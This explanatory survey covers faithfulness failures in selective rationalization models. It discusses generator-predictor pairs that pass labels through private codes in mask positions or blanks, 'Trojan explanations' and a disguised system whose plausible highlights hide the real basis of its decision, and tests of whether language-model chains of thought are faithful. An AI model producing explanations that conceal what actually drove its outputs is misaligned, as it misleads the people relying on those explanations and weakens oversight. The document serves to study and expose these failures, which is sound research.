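A generator can only send the label if it can work out the label. The 2016 generator has to learn to do this indirectly, through the predictor's loss. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* also tests an "introspective" generator, which receives a predicted label as an extra input when it selects words. A classifier makes that prediction from the full review. This was meant to help the generator find the right evidence, but according to the paper it makes degeneration worse, because the generator only needs to pass on the label it was given.

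The researchers compared the two designs on appearance ratings in two tests. In the first, the models read whole reviews and kept 10% of the words. In the second, they read only the sentences about appearance and kept about eight words. For this second test, the researchers also trained an extra predictor on the words left out, without letting it influence the generator.

| Selection | Accuracy, whole reviews | Selected words that annotators had marked | Accuracy, appearance sentences | Accuracy from the leftover words |
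|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7% | 17.8% | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 design | 82.1% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Introspective generator | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |

A predictor given all the words reached 87.6% accuracy on whole reviews and 87.1% on the appearance sentences. The introspective generator almost matched this with a tenth of the words, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would choose it. But its precision was 18 percentage points lower than the 2016 design's.

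Testing the leftover words reveals more. After the 2016 design took its eight words, the rest predicted the label less well than after a random removal, so this design seems to have selected real evidence. With the introspective generator, the rest predicted the label better than after a random removal. The generator may have taken words with very little evidence in them, or the extra predictor may have used the code in the gaps, since the complement has blanks just as the rationale does. Both explanations suggest that the predictions did not depend on the selected words alone.

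### One pixel for each digit

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of the first-word example for methods that train a selector and a predictor together, such as L2X and INVASE. Suppose that an input has D features and K possible labels, with K no larger than D, and that the full input determines the label. Suppose also that each additional selected feature increases the penalty. Then the selector in the best possible pair picks at most one feature for each input.

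The selector and predictor can reserve one feature for each label. To send label 3, the selector selects feature 3, whatever its value, and the predictor only has to learn which feature stands for which label. If an empty selection stands for one of the labels, they need one fewer feature.

This can happen even when labels are noisy. If the full input doesn't fully determine the label, the selector can encode the label's probability instead of the label itself. Selecting the first word could mean "90% positive", and selecting the second "80% positive". With 20 features there are more than a million masks, and each can stand for a different set of probabilities, so the predictor doesn't need the values of the selected features.

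Jethani and colleagues then found such a code in practice. They trained L2X on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and let it select only one pixel per image. Its predictor still classified 96.0% of the images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image.

A single pixel's shade doesn't carry enough information to identify the digit. If a pixel is either ink or background, its value carries at most 1 bit, and identifying one of ten equally common digits requires 3.3 bits. The choice among 784 positions can carry 9.6 bits, so most of the information must have come from the pixel's position. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to an independent evaluator, it identified 11.4% of the digits correctly, barely better than guessing.

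Jethani and colleagues built another jointly trained system for comparison, and it signalled some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting a few pixels or none. INVASE also did badly, but apparently for a different reason. It selected mostly the same pixels for every digit, which they attribute to poor optimization. The theorem describes the best possible pair, so a pair trained in practice may never learn such a code.

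### Features that decide which other features matter

A selector can also leave out an important feature while selecting others that matter. Jethani and colleagues describe patients arriving at a hospital with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, shows whether the heart is involved. If the result is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk of death. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray might be more useful.

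Troponin matters for every patient here, but a jointly trained selector doesn't need to select it. The selector can use the troponin value to select either the heart imaging or the X-ray, and the predictor then applies the rule for whichever one it receives. A doctor who read the explanation would see a relevant test result, but would not learn that troponin determined which test was relevant.

Jethani and colleagues use the term "control-flow features" for features that determine which branch of a decision process is followed. They prove that if each branch uses its own distinct set of features, and each selected feature adds to the penalty, then the best pair of selector and predictor leaves out any feature that only determines the branch.

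Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 independent features. The sign of feature 11 determines which of two formulas generates the label, so feature 11 matters for every input. On the three datasets, INVASE selected it for only 41%, 47% and 38% of inputs, and L2X for 24%, 31% and 62%. INVASE had the highest accuracy of the four methods on the first dataset, so leaving out feature 11 evidently didn't hurt its predictions there. Ideal training would have reduced these selection rates to zero. The researchers attribute the remaining selections to incomplete optimization in INVASE and to L2X having to select a fixed number of features, which left room for ones it didn't need.

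Ellinson and colleagues extend the theory with an example about a café. The café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is 20°C or more. Temperature matters every day, so every explanation should include it.

The selector can select one fewer feature on warm days by leaving out the temperature. Many methods replace unselected features with zero, and the predictor can learn that a temperature of exactly zero means "warm". (Real readings of exactly zero are too rare to cause confusion.) On cold days the selector gives the predictor the actual temperature. If 60% of days are warm, the options compare as follows.

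| Rule | Selected on cold days | Selected on warm days | Average number of features | Days without temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Temperature, coffee, hot chocolate | Temperature, coffee, iced coffee, iced tea | 3.6 | 0% |
| Zero means warm | Temperature, coffee, hot chocolate | Coffee, iced coffee, iced tea | 3.0 | 60% |
| The drinks reveal the weather | Coffee, hot chocolate | Coffee, iced coffee, iced tea | 2.6 | 100% |

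All three rules allow the same predictions, so the penalty on the number of features determines their ranking, and the intended rule ranks last. Jethani and colleagues describe the rule in the last row, which works because the two kinds of day involve different drinks.

The zero code works even when the same drinks matter in all weather. Suppose profit depends on coffee and cake all year, but the profit margins differ in warm weather. The selected drinks and cakes would then reveal nothing about the weather, but a zeroed temperature still would. The theorem of Ellinson and colleagues covers such cases, as well as numerical outcomes such as profit and any number of labels.

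The theorem requires a switch feature, which affects the outcome only through the category it falls into. In the café example, it makes no difference whether a warm day is 22°C or 30°C. The proof modifies the intended selector and predictor so that the selector drops the switch feature whenever it falls into one chosen category, and the predictor treats a blank there as a sign of that category. Predictions stay exactly as good because only the category mattered. Each selected feature adds a penalty of λ, so dropping this one lowers the total loss by λ times the category's share of the inputs. The intended explanation therefore never has the lowest loss.

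Researchers want to know how well the values of the selected features predict the outcome. The underlying mistake is that the loss measures how well the predictor does when it also sees which features are missing, and the selector chose those after looking at all the features.

The mask formula can miss this kind of code. If profits have the same distribution on warm and cold days, the mask alone carries no information about profit, so I(Y;M) is zero. But the mask still carries about one bit of information about the weather, which the predictor needs to interpret the sales figures.

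### A lower bound on missed features

Ellinson and colleagues also calculate how often a pair could leave out a switch feature. The selector can reserve the blank for any one category, and choosing the largest category leaves the feature out most often. The pair can therefore omit the feature at least as often as the largest category occurs, which is for 60% of inputs in the café example.

This is a lower bound on the worst case, not a minimum error rate for every trained system. At least one pair with a lower loss than the intended one omits temperature on 60% of days, but training may not find that pair, and other pairs may omit temperature more often. The rule in the last row of the café table omits it every day.

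Ellinson and colleagues ran their test on the same three artificial datasets that Jethani and colleagues used. Feature 11 is negative half of the time, so the bound is 50%. Over 20 runs on each dataset, INVASE identified feature 11 as important in about 51% of cases, almost exactly what the zero code would produce. Overall, INVASE found 90%, 83% and 90% of the features that mattered in the three datasets. Correcting only its mistakes on feature 11 raised these figures to 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.9%, so it had missed almost no other features that mattered.

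INVASE did no better with a million training examples than with 10,000, finding 90%, 84% and 90% of the important features in a single run on each dataset. This would be expected if the loss is the problem, because more data only brings the pair closer to the wrong optimum.

The evidence about L2X is weaker. It selected feature 11 in about 58% of cases, but it had to select five of the 11 features for every input, and a random choice of five would include feature 11 in 45% of cases. L2X also found only about half of the important features overall, so its omissions could easily come from poor training.

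Results also became erratic when the features were correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, INVASE identified feature 11 in only 6% of cases, averaged over one run on each dataset, and at 0.9 in 84%. Ellinson and colleagues point out that single runs vary a lot, but the 6% result shows that omissions can go far beyond the bound.

These tests require knowing the true importance of each feature, so they use artificial data. They show that the codes occur in trained networks, but they can't show how common switch features are in medical records or reviews.

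### Correlations created by selection

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that selection can create a correlation that the data doesn't contain. Take 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and suppose that every review contains a full stop. Finding a full stop in a review then reveals nothing about its label. Now suppose that the generator keeps a full stop in 400 of the 500 positive reviews and in 100 of the 500 negative ones. Of the 500 rationales that contain a full stop, 80% come from positive reviews:

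P(positive | full stop in the review) = 0.5

P(positive | full stop selected by this generator) = 0.8

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to an approximation in earlier work, which treated pairs of rationales and labels as if they came directly from the data. The pairs also depend on the particular generator that produces the rationales, so a pattern that is independent of the label in the reviews can depend on it in the rationales.

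Training can then amplify a small imbalance. If the generator initially keeps slightly more full stops from positive reviews than from negative ones, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as weak evidence that a review is positive. The generator can then lower the shared loss by keeping full stops in more positive reviews and fewer negative ones, which makes the evidence stronger. Liu and colleagues show a positive review of a "murky, semi-opaque honey" beer for which the 2016 design selected only a full stop. They say they cherry-picked this example.

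The argument holds only if the generator selects words differently for positive and negative reviews, a condition that matters for their experiment. If it kept or dropped each word at random, it would keep full stops equally often in both, apart from chance fluctuations, and no correlation would appear.

### The test with random fragments

Liu and colleagues used beer reviews labeled for aroma. They removed prediction from the generator's objective, leaving only the goal of keeping about 10% of the text, and they describe this as random selection. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor reached only about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contain very little sentiment, so the first predictor must have learned trivial patterns.

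This shows that high training accuracy is no evidence of a good rationale. But it seems to be poor evidence that the generator added a correlation, because this generator got no training signal from the labels, so nothing trained it to select differently for positive and negative reviews.

Overfitting is a simpler explanation. The training set has about 30,000 reviews with an average of 144 words, so a fragment has about 14 words. Identifying one review among 30,000 takes only about 15 bits, and 14 words usually contain more than that. The predictor could have memorized which fragments go with which labels.

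Testing on new reviews can distinguish the two explanations. A generator that signals "positive" with a full stop will do the same there, so the predictor's accuracy should hold up, whereas memorized labels won't help. The results from Liu and colleagues fit memorization much better than a code. They report that the predictor trained on random fragments did not generalize well to the validation set, and they mention overfitting. After repeating the test for appearance and palate, they add that only the true sentiment carries over to validation data.

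Validation accuracy is hard to interpret here in any case. The training set is balanced, but the validation set for aroma has 6,579 positive reviews and 2,218 negative ones, so a predictor that always answered "positive" would be about 75% accurate.

The 58% probably understates how much sentiment the fragments contain. The full-text predictor had never seen a review with 90% of its words missing, and may have done badly for that reason alone. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a predictor trained on a random 10% of the words reached 65.7% accuracy on appearance ratings. The comparison is rough because those ratings are for a different aspect. Still, it suggests that random fragments contain some evidence of sentiment, but far too little to reach 95% accuracy.

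None of this refutes the main claim of Liu and colleagues, which follows from simple arithmetic. A more direct test would be to train a generator in the usual way, then count how often a pattern occurs in new reviews and how often the generator selects it for each label. Their experiments with an attacker, a model that searches for patterns that mislead the predictor, are closer to this test than the experiments with random fragments are.

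### Three failures with different causes

It helps to keep three failures apart, and to keep all of them apart from overfitting.

| Problem | Example | Is the pattern linked to the label in the full reviews? | Does it work on new reviews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | Keep the first word for one label and the last for the other | It doesn't have to be | Yes, with the same generator |
| Correlation created by selection | The generator keeps full stops mostly from positive reviews | No | Yes, with the same generator |
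| Spurious correlation in the data | Praise for the taste predicts the appearance rating | Yes | Yes, if the new reviews have the same correlation |
| Overfitting | The predictor memorizes fragments of the training reviews | No | No |

A private code and a correlation created by selection often occur together, as with the full stop, but either can occur alone. Suppose a generator selects "pretty gross" from one review and "beautiful, creamy head" from another, and makes similar selections throughout the data. Its rationales for positive reviews may then contain more commas than those for negative reviews, even if commas are equally common in both kinds of review. Selection has created a correlation, but the rationales still contain the real reasons, and a human would read them correctly. The correlation becomes a private code if the predictor starts to rely on the commas and the generator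 stops selecting the adjectives. In the café example, the blank stands for warm weather, and this private code works without any correlation between the blank and the profit.

Spurious correlations come from the data, not from training two models together. Any classifier may use praise for the taste to predict the appearance rating, even one that reads the full review and gives no explanation. The selected words keep their ordinary meaning but describe the wrong aspect. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives a possible example from another task, naming the relation between two marked words in a sentence. In a sentence about a year spent "working for a software company" to pay off college loans, the marked words are "software" and "company". The system with a complement predictor also selected "working" and "loans", and the paper suggests that dataset bias may be responsible.

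Better data can reduce this last kind of error. Liu and colleagues used the less correlated reviews that Lei and colleagues had selected, so that flaws in the raw data would not confuse their results. Selecting reviews this way does not prevent a code that uses full stops, because full stops in the reviews were never correlated with the label.

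## Whether a prediction made from the explanation makes the explanation faithful

Some researchers would call the rationale "really" faithful, even though it tells a reader nothing about why the rating is negative. Their argument goes by the name of faithfulness by construction, and it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The predictor receives only the rationale.
2. Words that the predictor doesn't receive can't affect its output.
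3. Therefore, the rationale is the whole reason for the output.

Liu and colleagues describe the benefit as a "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. If this guarantee held, a bank whose rationales never include the applicant's sex could show that sex plays no part in its decisions.

### What the design guarantees

Whether the predictor receives only the rationale depends on whether the system removes the unselected words before any network mixes them with the rest. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe this problem in explanations based on attention weights. The vector at position 5 comes from a recurrent network, which may have moved information there from other words, so a large weight at that position doesn't necessarily mean that the fifth word matters. They also object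 more generally to calling a model interpretable when only part of it is.

The predictor can also receive more than the reader sees. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) tested a system that multiplies each word's vector by a value between 0 and 1. Every word with a value above zero counts as selected, so the highlighted text doesn't show how strongly each word reached the predictor.

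It is true that words the predictor doesn't receive can't affect what it does with a given rationale. But they can still affect the output of the whole system, because the review enters the computation twice:

output = p(g(X) ⊙ X)

Here g(X) is the generator's mask and p is the predictor. If the mask stays fixed, changing an unselected word does not change the predictor's input. But the generator also takes that word as input, so it may produce a different mask.

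In the first-word, last-word code, the generator keeps "really", the first word of the swamp-water review. Suppose someone rewrites all the complaints as praise but leaves the first and last words unchanged. With the old mask, the predictor still receives "really" as the first word and outputs "negative". If the generator reads the new review, it keeps the last word instead, and the predictor outputs "positive". The unselected words therefore determine the output even though the predictor never receives them.

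The bank's guarantee fails in the same way, because its generator could use the applicant's sex to choose the evidence it sends to the predictor, sending the strongest evidence in favor of each man and the weakest in favor of each woman.

The design therefore guarantees only that unselected words make no difference as long as the mask stays the same. Some generators come closer to the full guarantee. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) describes a version of A2R whose generator scores each word from a fixed vector, without reading the words around it, and keeps the highest-scoring pairs of adjacent words. Replacing an unselected word with one that scores no higher leaves the mask and the output unchanged. Such a generator also can't work out the label from the whole review and then signal it. Storek and colleagues replaced it with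 BERT, a language model that reads words in context, which removes this protection.

The conclusion is too strong even for the predictor alone. A predictor that receives "pretty gross" and a comma might use only the comma. The rationale limits what evidence the predictor could use, but doesn't show which parts it used or how.

### Four things a rationale can be faithful to

Much of the disagreement is about what a rationale should be faithful to. The table lists four possibilities and shows whether "really", the word selected by the first-word, last-word code, is faithful to each.

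| Faithful to | What the rationale should show | Is "really" faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor | Everything the predictor received | Yes, if the rationale includes the word's position |
| The generator and predictor together | What in the review led to the output | No, because the complaints led to it through the mask |
| A separate model that the pair explains | What that model used | No, if that model used the complaints |
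| The relation between reviews and ratings | Words that are evidence for the rating in the data | No, because a positive review could start with "really" too |

A rationale can also fail only one of these tests. If L2X selects "gross" to explain a classifier that counts commas, the word may be faithful to L2X's own predictor and to the data but not to the classifier.

The right standard depends on what the reader wants to know. A person contesting a decision needs a rationale that is faithful to the generator and predictor together, since both produced the decision. If the reader wants to learn what makes reviewers dislike a beer, the rationale needs to be faithful to the data. Liu and colleagues note that earlier research considered rationales faithful to the model's prediction, and ask whether those rationales are also faithful to the dataset.

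### What readers take a highlight to mean

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg observe that the literature accepts a highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input. They think this standard is too weak, because people also read a purpose into the highlight, as they do with human behavior. They call a faithful explanation "aligned" if the model works the way readers of the explanation assume it does.

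They list claims that a reader might attach to a highlight and group six of them into two readings. A reader may treat the highlight as a summary made before a decision, or as evidence for a decision already made.

| Claim about the highlighted text | Summary | Evidence | True of the first-word, last-word code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It supports the decision | | Yes | No |
| The selection came after the decision | | Yes | Yes, in effect |
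| It is enough to make the decision | Yes | Yes | Only through its position |
| The selection did not depend on the decision | Yes | | No |
| The selection came before the decision | Yes | | No |
| It includes all the information behind the decision | Yes | | No |

The two remaining claims are that the pattern of the mask is enough for the prediction and that the highlighted text explains nothing. Both are true of the code, but readers are unlikely to make them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a jointly trained pair can't guarantee any of the six claims in the table, because the generator may make a hidden prediction before it selects anything.

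Whether a highlight is aligned therefore depends on what someone claims about it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) explicitly treats alignment as a property of interpretations, not of the evidence. A mask that keeps "no lacing" is neither aligned nor misaligned until someone claims, for example, that these words decided the rating.

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for a highlight that carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect. They tested for this by training another classifier to predict a system's decisions from its masks alone. With masks from the 2016 design, the classifier reached 69.1% accuracy on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 41.4% on news topics, where guessing gives 25%. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used the masks.

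Their results for FRESH support this caution too. FRESH trains its selector and predictor separately, so the selector can't have developed a code with the predictor, but its masks also beat guessing on all six datasets. Some of the information in masks therefore probably comes from where the relevant words tend to occur.

A highlight can also mislead when its words keep their ordinary meaning. In a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The generator has learned that "Iran" usually goes with negative reviews, and replacing the word with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. People avoid giving such reasons, so a generator trained to imitate human highlights selects "disappointed" instead, and the predictor answers "negative". The reader sees what looks like an innocent mistake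 about "disappointed" and doesn't learn about the bias against "Iran".

They call this a dominant selector. It can work without a private code because "disappointed" is a negative word in ordinary English. A method that only removes codes could therefore miss it.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, in a procedure they call predict-select-verify. A classifier first makes its prediction from the full text. A selector then picks some of the words, which it does too late to influence the prediction. Finally, the classifier receives only those words, to check that it gives the same answer.

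This supports the evidence reading, but the highlight may still leave out the main reason. In the film example, a classifier that relied on "Iran" might also output "negative" when given only "disappointed", and the check would pass. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that their highlights don't include all the evidence the classifier used.

### An opaque generator

Zheng and colleagues see the same problem but want selection to come before prediction. They object that the check is unreliable because a classifier may behave arbitrarily on text with most of its words missing. Jacovi and Goldberg partly anticipate this by also training the classifier on texts with random highlights.

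Zheng and colleagues begin their philosophical argument with an ordinary classifier that reads the full text. A selector keeps the first word if the classifier's answer is positive and the first two if it is negative. A predictor then learns to recover the answer from the number of words. The system is as accurate as the classifier, but its rationales don't explain the answers.

The next step is to hide the trick. The selector now keeps the three most positive words if the classifier's answer is positive, and the three most negative if it is negative. A single network then learns to imitate the classifier and selector together. This network looks like an ordinary generator with sensible rationales, but the decision still comes from a classifier that nobody understands. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a rationale without knowing why the generator selected it is no better than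 accepting a black box's answer.

One objection to the argument from construction is that rationales are like the internal representations of an image classifier. The last layer of the classifier receives only a list of numbers from the earlier layers, but people don't usually regard that list as an explanation. The objection seems right, since the list also satisfies both of the argument's premises. But a person can check whether "pretty gross" is evidence for a negative rating, and can't do the same with a list of numbers. Even the disguised system selects words that support its answer, so its rationales may be faithful to the data, although they are unfaithful to the generator and predictor together.

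Zheng and colleagues trained two systems to sort sentences from film reviews into five levels of sentiment. One used the policy gradient from the 2016 design, and the other used the graded values described above. The researchers replaced single words with others of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative". Graduate students judged 100 of these replacements and found that 91 left the sentiment unchanged.

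Of the replacements that didn't change the prediction, 22.6% changed the rationale in the policy-gradient system and 33.5% in the graded one. In the graded system, more than 70% of the changes in selection affected words other than the replaced one, often at least five words away from it.

The researchers also asked graduate students to study ten examples of a system's selections and then tell real selections from mismatched ones. The students were right 45 times out of 80, while guessing would give about 40.

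This is decent evidence that the selections are hard to understand, although ten examples aren't much to learn from. It is weaker evidence that they are unfaithful. If a sentence contains several equally good reasons, a small change could switch the selection from one to another, and the predictor could rely on whichever one is selected. But the first-word, last-word code would do very well in both experiments. Replacing a word with a synonym wouldn't change which position the code selects as long as the prediction stays the same, and students could learn the rule from ten examples.

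### How defenders of selection reply

One reply is that bad rationales are implausible rather than unfaithful. Storek and colleagues say that the architecture guarantees that the prediction relies only on the rationale, but not that the rationale is plausible. They attribute implausible rationales to spurious correlations, private codes, and biases that the models may already have from earlier training, and they try to reduce the problem through training.

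They define faithfulness as how much the rationale reveals about which parts of the input were important to "the model's prediction". The reply works if "the model" means the predictor, but if it means the generator and predictor together, the first-word, last-word code is a counterexample.

Liu and colleagues answer Zheng and colleagues more directly. They attribute the failures partly to correlations created by selection, so they train the predictor to ignore patterns that have no link to the label in the original data. This could work against the undisguised trick, because the number of selected words is such a pattern. It is less likely to work against the disguised version, because strongly positive words do occur with positive ratings.

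A third defence is that a rationale only has to justify a prediction. Lei and colleagues originally wanted "interpretable justifications", and a justification can give good reasons for a prediction without describing how the system made it. This seems reasonable when the reader wants evidence about the beer. But a rationale that is only a justification can't show that the system is free of bias, as the example about Iran makes clear.

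### Self-consistency

An explanation can agree with all of a system's outputs without representing what produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) call this agreement self-consistency in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. The first-word, last-word code is highly self-consistent because each position always goes with the same answer.

Researchers usually test a large language model's written explanation of its answer by changing the input or the explanation and observing the output. For example, they insert a word that changes the answer, then check whether the new explanation mentions that word. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests compare outputs only with other outputs, and so measure self-consistency. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the parameters that produce the explanation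 could be entirely different from those that produce the answer. An explanation that passes one test might also prove inconsistent after another change to the input.

One study compared eight existing tests of faithfulness on 11 models and five tasks. For one Llama 2 model on one task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. On the same task, GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 0% on three tests and 100% on two others. Its answers hardly responded to the changes the tests made, which some tests count as a failure and others as a pass.

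Although the tests disagree, one of them could still measure faithfulness, but Parcalabescu and Frank argue that there is no ground truth to show which one. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. They say that it too measures self-consistency.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, try to create the missing ground truth. They make one version of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions London is unfaithful to the Berlin version, so a good test should give it a lower score.

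None of the tests the researchers tried was reliably better than chance across all models and tasks. On analogy questions where the explanation came before the answer, CC-SHAP picked the right explanation 94% of the time with one model and 32% with another. But these results depend on whether the edits changed the models' reasoning. In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits through the prompt, and their check suggests these edits often failed for the analogy questions.

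Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, accept the criticism and change the model instead of the text. They argue that deleting a reasoning step from the text doesn't delete the knowledge from the model, which may fill the gap itself. They have a model write out its reasoning, then train it to be less likely to produce one of the steps. They ask the question again and have the model answer without written reasoning. If the answer changes while the model's other abilities stay intact, they count the step as faithful.

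If the answer doesn't change, the training may have missed the real reasoning, or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that the test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) refines the score by measuring the share of steps that change the answer, instead of checking whether any step does.

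Researchers still use self-consistency as a measure of faithfulness. In one test in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), the model receives its own explanation, edited to support a different answer, and answers the question again. If the model switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. But the switch shows only that the model can follow an explanation it receives, as a predictor does when it reads "really" and answers "negative".

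## Adding an opponent to the training

The first-word, last-word code survives training because it doesn't raise either model's loss. The generator and the predictor both perform perfectly, and no other model receives the complaints that the rationale leaves out. One remedy is to add an opponent, a model that does well when the pair uses such a code, and to penalize the pair when the opponent does well. The four opponents in the table have different inputs and training goals, so they catch different failures.

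| Opponent | Input | Training goal | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement predictor | The words left out of the rationale | Predict the label | Evidence left outside the rationale |
| Counterfactual generator | A full review with the other label | Select words that pass for evidence of the wrong label | Patterns that are easy to find under either label |
| Source-aware predictor | The rationale and the source of the review | Predict the label with the help of the source | Correlations that differ between sources |
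| Attacker | A full review | Select words that the predictor assigns to the wrong label | Patterns that mislead the current predictor |

### A predictor for the leftover words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proposed the complement predictor. Let L_p be the predictor's average cross-entropy and L_c the complement predictor's. The generator minimizes

L_p + λ · max(L_p − L_c + h, 0) + penalties for length and fragmentation

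where h is a margin and λ a weight. The middle term, the gap term, is zero once the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least h.

Suppose h is 0.5 and the two labels are equally common. With natural logarithms, a model that can only guess has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

| What the generator selects | L_p | L_c | Gap term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first or last word, as a code | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
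| Conclusive evidence, but the leftover words still give odds of nine to one | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Conclusive evidence, but the leftover words still give odds of four to one | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All the evidence | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

The code now receives a penalty of 0.5λ, and a rationale that holds all the evidence receives none. The third row also receives no penalty, although someone reading only the leftover words could guess the label four times out of five. A larger margin would be stricter, but it can be impossible to satisfy. For example, if even the full review gives odds of only nine to one, L_p is at least 0.33 and L_c is at most 0.69. With a margin of 0.5, the penalty is then at least 0.13 whatever the generator selects.

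The complement predictor can also detect a position code from the blanks. If the mask determines the label, L_c can fall to zero even when the leftover words contain no evidence.

The paper proves that a selection rule is a global optimum of this loss if it satisfies sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness. L_p is lowest when the rationale is sufficient, the gap term is zero when the complement is uninformative enough, and the penalties are zero when the rationale is compact. A rule with all three properties therefore minimizes every term, and so their sum.

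This requires predictors powerful enough to bring their losses down to the conditional entropies, and a rule that satisfies all three conditions. If no such rule exists, the theorem doesn't apply, and the optimum is some compromise between the terms. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the optimum. To keep training stable, the researchers replaced both cross-entropies in the generator's reward with accuracies, so they trained on a slightly different objective.

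The experiments added the complement predictor to the 2016 design and to the introspective generator. The first two rows of the table are for whole beer reviews. Recall is the share of the words marked by annotators that the generator selected.

| Measure | 2016 design | With complement predictor | Introspective generator | With complement predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, 10% of words selected | 86.1% | 86.5% | 68.4% | 85.7% |
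| Recall, 20% of words selected | 80.0% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy from leftover words, appearance sentences | 74.6% | 73.2% | 85.8% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy from leftover words, relations | 36.8% | 30.9% | 56.6% | 29.1% |

The last row comes from the task of naming relations between words, which has 19 classes and rationales of about six words. The opponent helped the introspective generator most, as expected, because that generator had the worst degeneration. With 10% of the words selected, adding the opponent lowered accuracy on whole reviews only slightly, from 87.1% to 86.2%, and raised it on relations from 75.2% to 76.2%.

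In the appearance sentences, the words left outside the rationale still predicted the label with 73% to 74% accuracy, compared with 51.3% when no words were left. Either a lot of evidence stayed outside the rationale, or the blanks revealed the label.

People did worse with the leftover words than the complement predictor did. Two evaluators read reviews with the rationale blanked out, guessed the sentiment, and said whether they had seen enough to judge. They guessed correctly 63.5% of the time when the 2016 design had chosen the rationale, and 58.0% of the time when the introspective generator, trained with an opponent, had chosen it. They reported too little evidence in 43.5% and 54.0% of cases respectively. This is some evidence that the introspective generator's rationales captured more of what a person would use, but the comparison both changes the generator and adds the opponent, so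 we can't tell how much the opponent contributed.

Another experiment seems to have produced a code made of ordinary words. The researchers counted appearance scores above 0.5 as positive and limited the 2016 design to short rationales. The design tended to select colors, such as "dark-brown/black color", and reached an accuracy of 76.4%, against 82.3% for a model with the full text. Most appearance reviews begin with a color, so the generator nearly always has one to select. The paper suggests that the pair can use some color words to mean "positive" and others to mean "negative". The three-player method selected "huge tan" and "thick lacing" from the same review, and accuracy rose to 80.4%. The evidence for a code is indirect, since some drinkers may really prefer darker beers.

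### Where the complement predictor fails

The gap term stops working when a text repeats its evidence more times than the generator can select within the length limit. Suppose a review complains about the foam in five places and the generator may select only two of them. At least three complaints always remain, so the complement predictor can still find the label. L_c is then about zero and the gap term is about 0.5 for every possible selection, so the term does not train the generator to select a complaint rather than a code.

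Something like this may have happened with the AskUbuntu questions. With 20% of the words, adding the complement predictor to the 2016 design raised mean average precision from 43.6 to 48.6. The leftover words still scored 46.1, close to the rationale's score. The paper attributes this partly to each question having many informative words, and partly to a training procedure that may have stopped too early.

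A cleverer code can defeat the complement predictor even without repetition. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, give a counterexample with four film reviews, in which the generator uses the word "The" to signal a negation. These four reviews work in the same way:

| Review | Label | Rationale | Leftover words |
|---|---|---|---|
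| The acting is always good | Positive | good | The acting is always ▢ |
| The acting is never good | Negative | The … good | ▢ acting is never ▢ |
| The acting is always bad | Negative | bad | The acting is always ▢ |
| The acting is never bad | Positive | The … bad | ▢ acting is never ▢ |

The four rationales are all different, so the predictor can learn the label for each. The leftovers come in identical pairs with opposite labels, so the complement predictor can only guess. L_p is therefore zero, L_c is 0.69, and the gap term is zero.

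But the selected words are uninformative. Of the two reviews that contain "The" and "good", one is positive and the other negative. The same is true of each of the other selections. Someone who read the rationales in plain English would be wrong about both reviews that contain "never".

A generator that gives faithful explanations would select the last two words of every review. This is as accurate as the code, but the code selects only 1.5 words per review on average, so a penalty on each selected word would favor the code.

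Wäldchen and colleagues don't claim this is likely to happen in practice. The trick needs a word that reverses the meaning of another word, and such words are common in language. They also point out that the selected words overlap with phrases that are informative, such as "never good", and they think a more careful objective might solve the problem. Still, the example shows that a rationale can be uninformative even when it gives perfect accuracy and the rest of the text gives only chance accuracy.

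### Selecting evidence for both labels

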